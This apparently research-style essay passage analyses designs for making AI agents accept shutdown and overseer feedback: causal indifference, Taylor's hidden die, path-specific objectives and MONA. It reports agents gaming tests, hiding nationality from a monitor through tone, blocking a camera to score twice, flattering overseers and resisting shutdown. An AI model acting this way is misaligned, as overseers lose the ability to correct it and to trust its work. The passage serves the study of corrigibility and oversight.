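Suppose, using invented numbers, that the case without a press has a weight of 75%, an asteroid impact has a 99% chance and is worth −100 in ordinary utility, and the shutdown utility doesn't depend on the impact. Without an intervention, the ordinary part of the agent's score is 0.75 × (−99), or about −74, if it leaves the button alone. If it commits to pressing the button after an impact, the asteroid misses in every case without a press, so the ordinary part rises to 0. With an intervention, the ordinary part is about −74 under either plan, because holding the button up does not deflect an asteroid. To improve that part of its score, the agent has to look for a plan that does deflect the asteroid.

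The agent has to ignore its influence on the button both when it weights the two cases, press and no press, and when it works out what happens in each. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a forum post, proposes treating the probability of a press as independent of the agent's action, but the agent still conditions on the press when it estimates what will happen. Three years later, a reader pointed out that such an agent would enter a lottery and press the button if it lost. The probability it assigns to a press would stay the same, but a press would now be evidence of a losing ticket.

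The intervention also deletes the arrows into the press that are unrelated to the agent's action, so the agent disregards signs that a press is coming. A reader of Olah and Taylor (2016), *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, gave an example in which the agent sees a coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. The button is then pressed if the coin landed heads. The agent is rewarded for making a paperclip if the button is pressed and for making a staple if it isn't.

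Say the paperclip is worth 3 and the staple 2. Making a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails earns 2.5 on average. But an agent that intervenes on the press treats it as unrelated to the coin. With each case weighted at a half, the agent calculates that following the coin is worth 1.25 and always making paperclips is worth 1.5, so it always makes paperclips and earns 1.5 on average.

Two readers disagreed about whether this was a fault. One thought the agent was right to ignore the coin, since the coin matters only through the button. The other wanted an agent that could notice its overseers were about to shut it down, conclude that its goal was probably wrong and stop before it did more damage, which causal indifference gives an agent no reason to do.

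### Olah and Taylor's rule

Olah and Taylor wanted a general way to pursue a goal while ignoring any effect that travels through a chosen variable. Chris Olah had the idea and Jessica Taylor helped to formalise it. Applied to policies and the button, their rule scores an alternative policy π′ against the agent's present policy π like this:

v_π(π′) = P(press | π) · E[U | do(press), π′] + P(no press | π) · E[U | do(no press), π′]

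The agent's current policy determines the probability that the button is pressed. The agent holds that probability fixed while it evaluates every other policy, and the current policy is optimal if no alternative scores higher. The weights on the press and no-press cases are therefore the true probabilities under the policy the agent ends up with, but a policy can't raise its score by changing them.

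This can produce odd behaviour. Olah and Taylor describe a game with four actions and the following values:

| Action | What happens to the button | Value with no press | Value with a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Not pressed | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Overseers press it | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Not pressed | 9 | 0 |

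No single action is optimal. If the agent always makes 10 paperclips, the overseers always press the button, and given a press, the agent would do better to shut down at once. If the agent always shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, and given no press, it would do better to make paperclips. The only solution is to choose between these two actions with equal probability.

The agent then expects 5 but always gets 0. When it makes paperclips, the overseers press the button and the paperclips are worth nothing. When it shuts down at once, it gets no reward because nobody has pressed the button. However, it never destroys the button, even though doing so would have earned it 9. In a longer version with ten steps, a reader calculated that the agent would shut down on the first step, without being told to, four times in nine.

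Fixed weights make the search for a stable policy unnecessary. In the four-action game, making 10 paperclips and shutting down at once both score a total of 10 under equal weights. If the designers give the ordinary utility slightly more weight, the agent makes the paperclips and lets the overseers press the button.

### Taylor's three-sided die

Taylor's 2016 construction uses fixed weights and replaces the imagined intervention with a real but very rare one. Before the button can be pressed, a hidden mechanism rolls a three-sided die. With a tiny probability ε, the mechanism blocks the button so that nobody can press it. With the same probability ε, it presses the button itself. With the remaining probability, 1 − 2ε, it does nothing and the button responds to physical force as usual. The agent sees whether the button goes down but never sees the die.

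The agent's utility is

q · U_N if the mechanism blocks the button

(1 − q) · U_S if the mechanism presses the button

0 if the mechanism does nothing

Here q is a constant between 0 and 1. The agent's expected utility is

ε · (q · E[U_N | do(no press)] + (1 − q) · E[U_S | do(press)])

The factor ε is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. When q is one half, the agent therefore ranks policies exactly as the original objective does.

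This agent gains nothing by using force to press the button or to prevent a press. If the mechanism has blocked the button or is pressing it, force cannot change the outcome. Force works only when the mechanism is inactive, and the agent's utility is then 0 whatever it does. For the same reason, the agent gains nothing by persuading the overseers to press or not to press.

The agent still obeys in ordinary cases because it cannot tell them apart from the rare ones in which the mechanism controls the button. When it sees the button go down, a person has almost certainly pressed it. The agent shuts down because its choice affects its utility only if the mechanism pressed the button, and in that case it should shut down. Likewise, if the button stays up, the agent continues its task as if the mechanism had blocked the button. The die has to stay hidden because an agent that found out the mechanism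 was inactive would have no reason to do anything in particular, including shutting down.

Like Armstrong's detonator, Taylor's version relies on a rare random event, but it needs no compensation because it ignores every case in which the agent's influence over the button could matter.

Until the agent sees the button, it pursues a mixture of two goals and doesn't know which it will have to serve. It therefore has a reason to gather resources that would help with either, such as money or equipment, and to put off important decisions. Suppose it can order all its building materials now or wait until it has seen the button. If it orders now, the project is worth 10 but a shutdown is worth −6, because it would have to clear a half-stocked site. If it waits, the project is worth 9.5 and a shutdown 2. Adding the two values with equal weights gives 4 for ordering now and 11.5 for waiting, so the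 agent waits.

A cautious person would also wait if they thought a button press was likely, but the agent would wait even if a press were very unlikely. Its overseers may be happier that it postpones decisions than that it gathers resources, because the objective doesn't limit how much it collects.

### How much should it cost to stay able to stop?

The constant q sets how much weight the agent gives each case. Taylor notes that a q very close to 1 gives a variant of utility indifference, while a q equal to the actual probability of a press gives Olah and Taylor's rule. The choice matters in the machinery example, where convenient software gains 1 in the world where the button is not pressed and loses 100 in the world where it is. The agent writes the obedient software as long as the shutdown utility has more than 1/101, or about 1%, of the total weight.

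Choosing the weights also settles how to scale the two utilities because, as So8res pointed out, doubling the weight on U_S has the same effect as doubling every number in U_S. With equal weights, the agent will give up one unit of ordinary utility to avoid losing one unit of shutdown utility. It would therefore give up as much as 100 units of ordinary utility to keep its machinery obedient. The project is worth only 10 or 11, so the agent would abandon it rather than build machines it couldn't stop.

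The causally indifferent agent would give up the same amount even if the chance of a press were one in a million. An agent that weighted the two utilities by the real probability of a press would give up only about 0.0001. The causally indifferent agent would give up a million times as much because it weights the two utilities equally.

Using the real probability of a press also has a problem. An agent's estimate of how likely its overseers are to stop it may be wrong, and an agent that is sure it's doing well may be the one that most needs stopping. Under Olah and Taylor's rule, such an agent would write software that ignores a press whenever it thought the chance of one was below about 1%, and it might not watch for the order at all. A reply to *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* describes an agent whose assumed probability comes from a policy of acting at random. People would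 have no reason to shut down an agent that only acted at random, so the agent becomes confident that no press will come and makes no effort to look at the button.

Soares and colleagues had left open how much effort an agent should put into staying able to stop, and causal indifference at least rules out endless checking. Suppose the machinery has a 10% chance of ignoring a press, which would reduce shutdown utility by 100, and each check reduces ordinary utility by 0.1 and halves the chance of failure. If the agent gives equal weight to the button being pressed and not being pressed, the first check reduces the expected loss by 5 and the sixth by about 0.16. A seventh would reduce it by less than 0.1, so the agent stops after six. If it weighted a press at one in a million, it would not make even the first check. With equal weights and a failure that reduced shutdown utility by a million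 instead of 100, it would make 19 checks.

No single weight suits every decision, though. In the 2014 discussion, lackofcheese worried about an AI that decides it must take over the world to save it. The AI builds an army of subagents and concludes that making them obey shutdown orders isn't worth the risk to its plan. The ordinary utility at stake is so large that it outweighs the penalty for a failed shutdown, just when such a failure would be most dangerous. Increasing the weight on shutdown would fix this case, but then shutdown would dominate small decisions. To solve this, lackofcheese suggested a shutdown utility that penalises large failures more heavily than small ones, which adds to the work of defining a proper shutdown.

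The theorem by Carey and Everitt raises a similar difficulty. It guarantees obedience only if k is large enough, and how large depends on the policies available. If an action gains 1 in ordinary utility and leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance that the agent won't shut down when told to, k has to exceed 1,000 to deter it. If the chance is one in a million, k has to exceed a million. A large enough k exists because the model contains a finite number of policies, but the designers would have to know those policies to calculate it.

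*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) replaces the fixed weights with a negotiation between two parts of the agent. One part maximises U_N as if an intervention had ruled out a press, and the other maximises U_S as if an intervention had caused one. If either part vetoes an action, the agent takes a default action instead. Each part is certain that its own assumption about the button is correct, so each will agree to give the other full control if that assumption turns out to be wrong. Before the press, the agent can take only actions that both parts rate at least as highly as the default. The part that maximises U_S, the shutdown utility, would normally veto building machinery that ignores a press.

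A discussion under the proposal shows that this design needs the interventions too. In a reader's example, three situations are equally likely: somebody presses the button, nobody does, or the agent gains control of it. The first two are worth 0 to both parts. The third is worth 6 to the part with the ordinary task and −6 to the part that cares about shutdown. If the two parts condition on whether the button is pressed, they agree that the agent should leave it unpressed whenever it gains control. Compared with pressing it, this raises the ordinary part's expected utility from 0 to 3 and the shutdown part's from −3 to 0. With interventions, the two parts expect 2 and −2 whatever the agent does with the button, so neither gains from a deal about it. A.H. (2024), in *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*, analysed a similar negotiation without the interventions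 and found that it failed. Wentworth replied that the interventions were the main thing missing, because they remove the incentive to manipulate the button.

The designers still have to choose weights when the parts negotiate, because they must decide how much bargaining power each part gets. Wentworth and Lorell would give most of it to the part with the ordinary task. The designers also have to choose the default action. The obvious default, doing nothing, may fully satisfy a part whose only goal is for the agent to shut down, and that part would then veto every other action.

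## What happens when the overseer's feedback is the thing an agent ignores?

Overseers mostly correct an agent without shutting it down. For as long as it runs, they rate its answers, revise its instructions and change their minds about what they want, and the agent can influence all of this. In a post for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues explain why such influence is hard to block. People have to see what an agent did before they can judge it, so its behaviour affects its feedback through them. An AI assistant that points out the agent's errors, or a tool for inspecting its internal workings, makes the overseer harder to fool, but the agent still gets better feedback if it manages to fool them.

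A causally indifferent agent would act on feedback when it arrives, just as it acts on a button press, but would ignore its own effect on the feedback when deciding what to do. A button has only two states, so the designers can score the agent in both. They can't do this for everything an overseer might come to believe or ask for, so they need a rule for choosing which feedback the agent should assume.

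### An objective that holds the feedback fixed

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a general rule that divides the world into an ordinary part, which the agent may use as it likes, and a delicate part, Z, which it should not use as a means to an end. Something is delicate if it is hard to say which of its states would be good, and if deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example, since it may be wrong for anyone to rank them for a machine to promote. An overseer's feedback also fits this description, since designers rarely know in advance what it ought to be.

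To score an action a, the designers choose a default action ā and calculate

score(a) = E[U with action a, and Z as it would have been under ā]

where U is the agent's total reward. Everything outside Z responds to the action the agent is considering, while Z responds to the default. This cuts every route from the action to Z, including indirect routes through the ordinary part of the world. The agent can still observe Z, and Z can still affect the reward. But no path leads from the action through Z to the reward any more, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over Z.

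Suppose an AI assistant writes a weekly report, and its overseer reads each one before setting the instructions for the next. A candid report is worth 6 this week and leads to strict instructions, under which next week's work is worth 5. A flattering report is worth 5 this week but leads to lax instructions, under which next week's work is worth 9.

| Report | Score for an ordinary agent | Score with next week's instructions held fixed |
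|---|---|---|
| Candid | 6 + 5 = 11 | 6 + 5 = 11 |
| Flattering | 5 + 9 = 14 | 5 + 5 = 10 |

The ordinary agent flatters the overseer. When the default is a candid report, the path-specific agent assumes it will get strict instructions no matter what it writes, so flattery would only make this week's report worse.

An agent that takes a sequence of actions also needs an assumption about its own later behaviour. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt use the policy that the agent currently expects to follow, which reduces each choice to a single decision. The agent recalculates the score before every action, starting from Z's actual state at that point.

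The score describes a situation that never happens, in which the agent acts one way and the overseer responds as if it had acted another way. Beyond a single step, real-world experiments cannot in general determine this score, so the designers need a simulation or further assumptions about how the parts of the world affect each other.

### Which feedback should the agent assume?

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways of estimating what Z would have been. The most principled is to choose a trustworthy default policy and simulate how Z would change under it. For the weekly reports, this means predicting how the overseer would respond to a series of candid reports, which requires a good model of the overseer. Designers who lack such a model can forecast Z from how it tends to change by itself, for example by assuming that overseers make their instructions a little stricter each week.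 The simplest option is to use a fixed value, such as today's instructions, which works if the instructions are unlikely to change much.

Whichever method the designers choose, the value they assume for the feedback must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the agent is considering. If they base the forecast on the overseer's mood after reading this week's report, the agent's action could again affect its score through the overseer's reaction, which the objective is supposed to prevent.

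The choice also affects how well the agent plans. Suppose the overseer is about to replace the weekly reports with a live dashboard. An agent that assumes its instructions won't change may start on reports that nobody will want, while an agent with a good simulation can prepare for the change. Neither agent has a reason to delay the change or argue for it.

Several earlier designs are versions of the same objective. The recommender from the first section, which is rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts, uses a fixed value. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also count Olah and Taylor's rule as a special case that deals mostly with single decisions.

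### A person on the path

In the first experiment, an agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route takes so much time that the agent gets a reward of only 1. The short route would earn it 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into a river and walk through. The person's position is the delicate part of the world.

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets 10. The path-specific agent uses a fixed value, so it evaluates every plan as if the person will stay on the path. Under that assumption, the short way leads nowhere and pushing achieves nothing, so the agent takes the long way and gets 1.

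Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tested an agent that took a random action 10% of the time, and so occasionally pushed the person by accident. To compare the results with what people would want, they calculated a second score that subtracts 11 for pushing. The agents never received this score.

| Agent | Reward | Reward less 11 for pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
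| Path-specific, with random actions | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last agent's average reward is higher than 1 because it makes use of its accidents. Once the person is in the river, the agent assumes they will stay there, so it takes the short way. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt think this is often the right behaviour, because the agent adapts to changes it did not seek.

The path-specific objective is less attractive if somebody is drowning. Suppose a rescue isn't part of the task, but the agent could pull the person out for a penalty of 0.1. An ordinary agent would leave them in the river because a rescue would close the shorter route again. The path-specific agent would leave them there because it assumes their position won't change, so a rescue would bring it only the penalty. The objective removes the agent's motive to cause the harm but gives it no motive to undo it. Similarly, if an overseer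 misread a candid report and gave lax instructions as a result, the assistant would follow them and would gain nothing by pointing out the misunderstanding.

### Influence without a motive

An agent with no reason to influence its overseer may still do so as a side effect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt studied this in a simulated recommendation service that David Krueger and colleagues had built. A population of small neural networks recommends articles on 10 topics to 10 types of user. Users who click on a recommendation become more likely to return, and every user becomes slightly more interested in the topics they see. The networks learn to predict clicks, and every 10 steps copies of the best ones replace the worst. This selection favours networks that have made their users more predictable.

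In the simulation, the users' preferences were delicate but their loyalty to the service was not. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt removed any effect on preferences from the score that determined which networks were copied. They tried all three ways of estimating what the preferences would have been and ran the simulation with 100 random seeds.

Preferences drifted more slowly with all three methods than with the ordinary score. The default policy, which recommended topics at random, did slightly better than the forecast and the fixed value. The recommendations remained about as accurate as before, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer. However, preferences still drifted, because users in this simulation always become more interested in what they see. Even purely random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly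 showed people the same topics.

The objective is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning unmotivated side effects are unlikely to change it for the worse. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily for somebody who knows where to press but stays shut if people fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. Similarly, a website that makes users type "Delete my repo" before deleting their work protects them from accidents but not from an attacker.

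A single bad side effect can show that something is unstable, but nobody can prove that it is stable under everything an agent might do. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call stability "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree". They think the code that calculates a reward may be stable if it is well isolated, and that political beliefs may be stable too, because they already withstand pressure from many sides. An overseer's judgement seems a harder case, because an overseer may stop reading reports carefully after a hundred good ones in a row, even if the agent wrote them only to do its job well.

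An agent penalised for any change in the overseer's views has a reason to stop people from changing their minds, even when nothing it did would be the cause. It might keep a user from discovering a new interest, or an overseer from having second thoughts. A path-specific agent has no such reason, but it also does nothing to prevent echo chambers. Ward and colleagues say that the penalised agent tries not to influence people, while the path-specific agent doesn't try to influence them. They note that adding the penalty to a path-specific objective would bring back some of the bad incentives.

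### The sword and the mace

Armstrong and Gorman (2021) show in *Counterfactual control incentives* that an agent's side effects can push a variable steadily in one direction even though its objective gives it no reason to. Their example is a mobile game that chooses each new player's opponent and tries to make the player spend money. A player who loses to somebody with an expensive weapon may decide that the weapon is the key to winning and buy it. To stop the game from exploiting this, the designers have it predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed.

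This works if the choice is between a plain longsword and a flashy sword that costs more but is no better. The player learns the same thing about fighting with swords from either opponent. Facing the flashy sword also changes the player's opinion of the two weapons, but the prediction leaves out that change. Both matches therefore lead to the same predicted purchase, the cheaper longsword, and the game gains nothing by showing off the expensive one.

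Now replace the flashy sword with an equally flashy mace. A player who loses to a mace comes to overrate maces but also learns how to use one. The designers hold the player's opinion fixed and leave their skill free to change, so the game has to predict what somebody would buy if they had learned to use a mace without coming to prefer it. It has never seen such a player. The data support two explanations equally well:

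- Players buy the mace because they have come to prefer it.
- Players buy the mace because they have learned to use it.

If the game's model relies on the first explanation, holding opinions fixed works as planned. If it relies on the second, the model still predicts mace sales, and the game keeps matching new players against opponents with maces. The new players' opinions shift as they did before the designers intervened.

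More data may not fix this. Armstrong and Gorman imagine that the only players who learn to use the mace without coming to prefer it are unusual ones, such as an artist who buys it for its looks. The game would then base its treatment of all players on those few. They expect this problem whenever the protected variable shares information with a variable the designers left unprotected. An overseer's approval is likely to share information with their mood, their workload and what they know about the agent, and the agent could use any of these as a stand-in for approval.

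The researchers who introduced the idea of a control incentive accepted that side effects remain possible and added "instrumental" to its name.

Cutting the route can still help, as a commenter on the post showed with a site that plans a sequence of five suggested posts. A user has a 50% chance of following each link to a post about cats. Only 40% of users follow the first link to a post about pandas, but those who do become keen enough to follow every later panda link. Five panda posts earn an average of 5 × 0.4 = 2 clicks, and five cat posts earn about 0.97. If the site ignores its effect on users' opinions, it expects about 0.66 clicks from the panda posts, so it shows cats. In this example, the site knows exactly how opinions affect clicks, and it can't use anything else as a proxy for those opinions.

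### What the overseer would have said

An agent that ignores its influence on feedback could then follow either the feedback it gets or the feedback it would have got under the default policy. The concert robot from the earlier section, which gives everyone a wristband at the door to sell more drinks at the bar, shows the difference. Besides the corrective reward, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two ways to remove the robot's motive to do this.

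In the policy counterfactual, the robot's reward at the bar depends on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. An ID check always reveals whether somebody is old enough to drink, so in effect the reward depends on the customer's age. The robot can't change anyone's age by handing out wristbands, so it has no motive to hand out extra ones. The default policy, checking everyone's ID, doesn't have to be a good one. A robot that followed it would do badly, because it loses a point each time it asks for ID, but the actual robot only has to work out what the checks would have shown.

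The causal counterfactual uses the spot checks that staff make on one person in a hundred. The robot gains 1 for serving a customer staff have checked and found old enough, and loses 1 for serving one they have found too young. Serving anyone else scores 0. Staff correct any mistake they find, so everyone they have checked has the right wristband, whatever the robot did at the door. Handing out extra wristbands therefore again gains the robot nothing at the bar.

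The robot often can't tell whether staff have checked a customer. A customer with a wristband has either been found old enough or not been checked, so the robot can only gain by serving them. A customer without one has either been found too young or not been checked, so the robot can only lose by serving them. It therefore serves only customers with wristbands. Taylor's die works similarly, because the agent's reward there also depends on rare cases that it can't distinguish from ordinary ones.

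In the concert model, the two robots normally behave alike, but they would treat a customer who looks too young and has a wristband differently. Looks indicate age correctly two-thirds of the time, so if nobody has corrected the wristband, the chance that this customer is old enough is about 34%. The robot with the policy counterfactual refuses to serve them, while the robot with the causal counterfactual serves them.

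The refusal may well be the better decision. But if the wristband stands for an overseer's order, the robot with the policy counterfactual treats the order as evidence of what the overseer would have said in other circumstances, and disregards it if the rest of the evidence suggests otherwise. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that this design is not useful for people who want actual control over the agent, and they offer the causal counterfactual for that purpose. They prove that once an event is settled, an agent with the causal design maximises the reward the designers attached to that event.

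Overseers often give an order because of something the agent actually did. If the report-writing assistant deletes a shared folder, its overseer will tell it to stop. The overseer wouldn't have given that order if the assistant had followed a default policy of writing candid reports, so an assistant that follows the hypothetical overseer carries on. The assistant also has to work out what the hypothetical overseer would say. If it gets this wrong, the real overseer can't correct it with another order, because the assistant may disregard that one too.

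The policy counterfactual has an advantage when the real feedback is corrupt. If somebody threatens the overseer or steals their password, an agent that follows real orders will obey the intruder, but the intruder can't influence the hypothetical overseer. Designers who want this protection have to give up some control.

An agent with a path-specific objective may follow its real overseer or a hypothetical one who has seen only the default policy, depending on when the comparison with that policy starts. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt restart the comparison from the real situation before each decision. The agent therefore follows a new instruction as soon as it arrives, and ignores only the influence that its next action will have on later instructions. If the comparison always started from the first day, the agent would keep following the hypothetical overseer. Restarting leaves the real overseer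 in charge, but the agent then also acts on that overseer's mistaken instructions.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a related idea on language models at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that lead to high rewards later, which may include actions that make a later evaluation easier to pass. A MONA agent learns only from the reward for its current step:

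reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. It must not depend on how the action turns out. The agent can still learn long-term plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer beforehand.

In a causal diagram, MONA removes the paths from an action through later states to later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no instrumental control incentive over anything after the current step, including the overseer's later judgements. The agent still has such an incentive over the approval it is about to receive, so it may try to persuade the overseer that a bad action is a good one. The overseer remains in actual control, because the agent learns from what the overseer really thinks of each step.

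Farquhar, Varma and colleagues cite the 2022 paper on path-specific objectives among earlier analyses of incentives, but they don't use it to define their method, MONA. They describe the recommender with the frozen opinions as a special case of MONA. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt had already classified that recommender as a path-specific objective, so the two methods overlap at least in this case.

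In the first of three experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for writing valid, correct tests, whether or not they were thorough, and then for passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that a bad program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a hidden set of better tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better. Both methods used the same rewards, and the difference held across ten random seeds. The model was already good at programming, so the experimenters had to tell it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

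In the second experiment, the same model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, and the monitor detected almost none of this. For the same finances, the model described an English applicant, whom it was supposed to reject, more negatively than a Welsh one, whom it was supposed to accept. The model trained with MONA was about as accurate as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its results.

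The third experiment used a small simulated grid in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. Agents that optimised over enough steps learned to block the camera, but fully myopic agents did not.

The protection disappears if approval depends on results. In another version of the loan task, approval for a summary depended on whether a frozen copy of the model used it to make the right decision. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, this time to the frozen copy. An overseer who sees a bad result can therefore judge the next action differently, but should not use the result to grade the action that caused it. This restricts oversight, because people often recognise a mistake only by its results.

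MONA does not prevent tricks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could have written a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. The method also rules out good plans that the overseer cannot understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025, for which they thought monitoring was enough.

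They also assumed that approval comes from a reasonably good overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the overseer in the camera task with trained classifiers. In the data released with the original experiment, agents blocked the camera and scored twice 91.5% of the time with ordinary reinforcement learning and never with MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. With the best of Heath's trained overseers, the agent also never cheated, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The agent had barely learned to push one box into the hole, so it had little chance to learn the trick with the camera, and the absence of cheating is only weak evidence that a trained overseer would be good enough.

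## Will an agent that ignores its effects on overseers preserve, repair or warn about their oversight?

A causally indifferent agent has a reason to maintain only some of the means by which people oversee it. Which ones it maintains depends on the event that its designers have it treat as beyond its influence. The agent will spend resources to maintain whatever turns that event into a shutdown, but not whatever leads up to the event, which always includes the overseer's knowledge of what the agent is doing. A utility-indifferent agent won't spend resources on any of these means, except by accident.

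### Six things that can go wrong on a building site

Take an agent that runs a building site. It keeps a daily log, which the overseer reads in the site office before deciding whether to stop the work. A button in the office sends a signal down a wire to the agent. The agent then shuts itself down and orders its cranes and diggers to halt:

what the overseer knows → request to shut down → button → signal → agent's response → machines halt

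Any part of the oversight can fail. The log may stop recording accidents, or the overseer may stop reading it carefully. The button may jam, the wire may corrode, the agent's shutdown program may contain a bug, and a crane may not respond to the order to halt.

To compare the six faults, assume that putting any of them right costs the agent 1 in ordinary utility, and that failing to stop when told takes 100 off its shutdown utility. If a causally indifferent agent gives the two utilities equal weight, a repair is worth

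100 × (reduction in the chance of failing to stop, with a press imposed) − 1

A repair that turns certain failure into certain success is worth 99, and one that makes no difference to what happens after an imposed press is worth −1. The agent therefore makes any repair that reduces the chance of failure by more than one percentage point, even if it thinks a real press is very unlikely.

The log fails this test. When the press is imposed, an outside force produces the order, so the agent stops just as reliably with a blank log as with a complete one. A reader commenting on Thornley's theorems argued that people want to preserve the causal connection between bad outcomes and a press, whatever that implies for the probability of a press. If an agent has hidden the button and everyone is unhappy, the agent ought to shut down even though nobody can reach the button. An intervention on the press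 removes this connection, so a causally indifferent agent can't gain by preserving it.

### Where does the cut fall?

The "press", treated so far as a single event, could mean the overseer's request, the movement of the button or the arrival of the signal at the building site. Versions of causal indifference differ in which of these they intervene on. In the model by Soares and colleagues, the agent learns from an observation whether somebody has pressed the button, so the most direct translation of their model intervenes on the received signal. Taylor's hidden die blocks or presses the physical button. Carey and Everitt intervene on the human's request.

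If the designers place the intervention at the received signal, the agent has a reason to maintain its own shutdown program and the obedience of its machines, but not the wire, because the intervention delivers the signal even if the wire is corroded. If they place it at the physical button, the agent also has a reason to maintain the wire, because the signal from an imposed press still has to reach the agent. It has no reason to free a jammed button, since the intervention moves the button anyway. If they place it at the request, the agent also has a reason to free the button, because the overseer must be able to act on the request.

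The table shows what each repair is worth to the agent when the fault would otherwise certainly block the next step. These results follow from the definitions of the two designs and the assumed costs, not from a published analysis.

| Fault | Cut at the received signal | Cut at the physical button | Cut at the overseer's request | Utility indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log omits accidents | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
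| Overseer only skims the log | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Button jams | −1 | −1 | 99 | −1 |
| Wire corrodes | −1 | 99 | 99 | −1 |
| Shutdown program has a bug | 99 | 99 | 99 | −1 |
| Crane ignores the order to halt | 99 | 99 | 99 | −1 |

Carey and Everitt can count repair as part of obedience because they intervene on the request. Their theorem for causal indifference therefore covers the repair of everything between the request and the shutdown. The theorem would not cover repair of the wire or the button if it were applied to the received signal instead.

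The utility-indifferent agent makes none of the repairs because each one lowers by 1 the ordinary utility it would get without a press. Once a signal arrives, it will repair the crane if it still can. Its neglect does lasting harm when a fault takes longer to repair than the overseers can wait, or when the signal never arrives.

The last column also assumes that a press is not evidence of how the work is going. If it is evidence, the utility-indifferent agent may value the wire for the wrong reason. Suppose the project is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, and the overseer presses the button whenever it is worth 0, but a loose wire carries only 1% of presses. The cases in which no signal arrives are then worth about 5.03 on average. A sound wire would raise that average to 10, so the agent gives up 1 unit of value to repair it. But if the overseer presses the button whenever the project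 is worth 10, because the ordinary utility is mistaken, a sound wire would lower the average from about 4.97 to 0, so the agent leaves the wire loose. The same habit of managing the news led the agent to build the arm in the coin example.

### What does moving the cut cost?

The agent maintains more of the chain when the cut is closer to the overseer, so the request looks like the best place for the cut. But the request is also the hardest event to define, because it is something a person does, whereas a received signal is a value in the agent's software. The designers would have to decide whether a shout across the site or an email from the overseer's deputy counts as a request.

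The designers' definition of a request matters because it determines which shutdowns the agent has reason to prevent. In the world where an intervention rules out a request, the agent pursues its ordinary task and gains by preventing any shutdown that no request has caused. It would cover the button so that a careless visitor couldn't lean on it, and the overseers might appreciate that. But if the definition left out orders from a new site manager, the agent would have the same reason to keep the new manager away from the button.

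Taylor's die would also need to change, because a mechanism that can press a button can't make a person want to press it. The designers could instead run rare drills, in which a hidden random draw determines whether the overseer must order a shutdown or must not order one. The agent would be unable to tell a drill from a real order, and the overseer would have to follow the draw even when there was good reason not to.

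Cutting at the request rather than at the button makes the imagined worlds more coherent. In *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016), Taylor complains that the agent has "weird beliefs" about how the button press relates to people's intentions, which can affect how it treats their other ways of stopping it. With the cut at the button, the agent imagines a button that goes down although nobody wanted it to. Moving the cut to the request makes the button agree with the request, but the agent then imagines an overseer who orders a shutdown for no reason connected with the site.

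The log has no value to the agent wherever the designers make the cut. They could, for example, intervene on the overseer's knowledge, having the agent imagine one overseer who has learned of an accident and another who has not. The agent would then want the first overseer's knowledge to lead to a shutdown. It would still have no reason to make sure that the real overseer learned about real accidents, because the intervention would set what the overseer knows regardless of what the log contained.

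Even after the cut, how much the agent values a safeguard depends on its own estimate of what might fail. For example, a second line might run straight from the button to the cranes, so that they stop even if the agent doesn't pass on the order. If the agent believes that its own order has a 99.9% chance of getting through, the second line reduces the chance of failure by at most 0.1 percentage points. By the formula above, that is worth 0.1, so the agent won't give up 1 to maintain the line. People install a separate line in case the agent is less reliable than it believes, but that overconfidence also makes the agent undervalue the line. A larger penalty for failing to stop would help, but it would have to grow as the agent became more confident.

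### Preserving, repairing and warning are different tests

Under Soares and colleagues' informal account of corrigibility, an agent must preserve its programmers' ability to correct it, and must repair broken safety measures or at least report them. An agent can meet one of these requirements and fail another.

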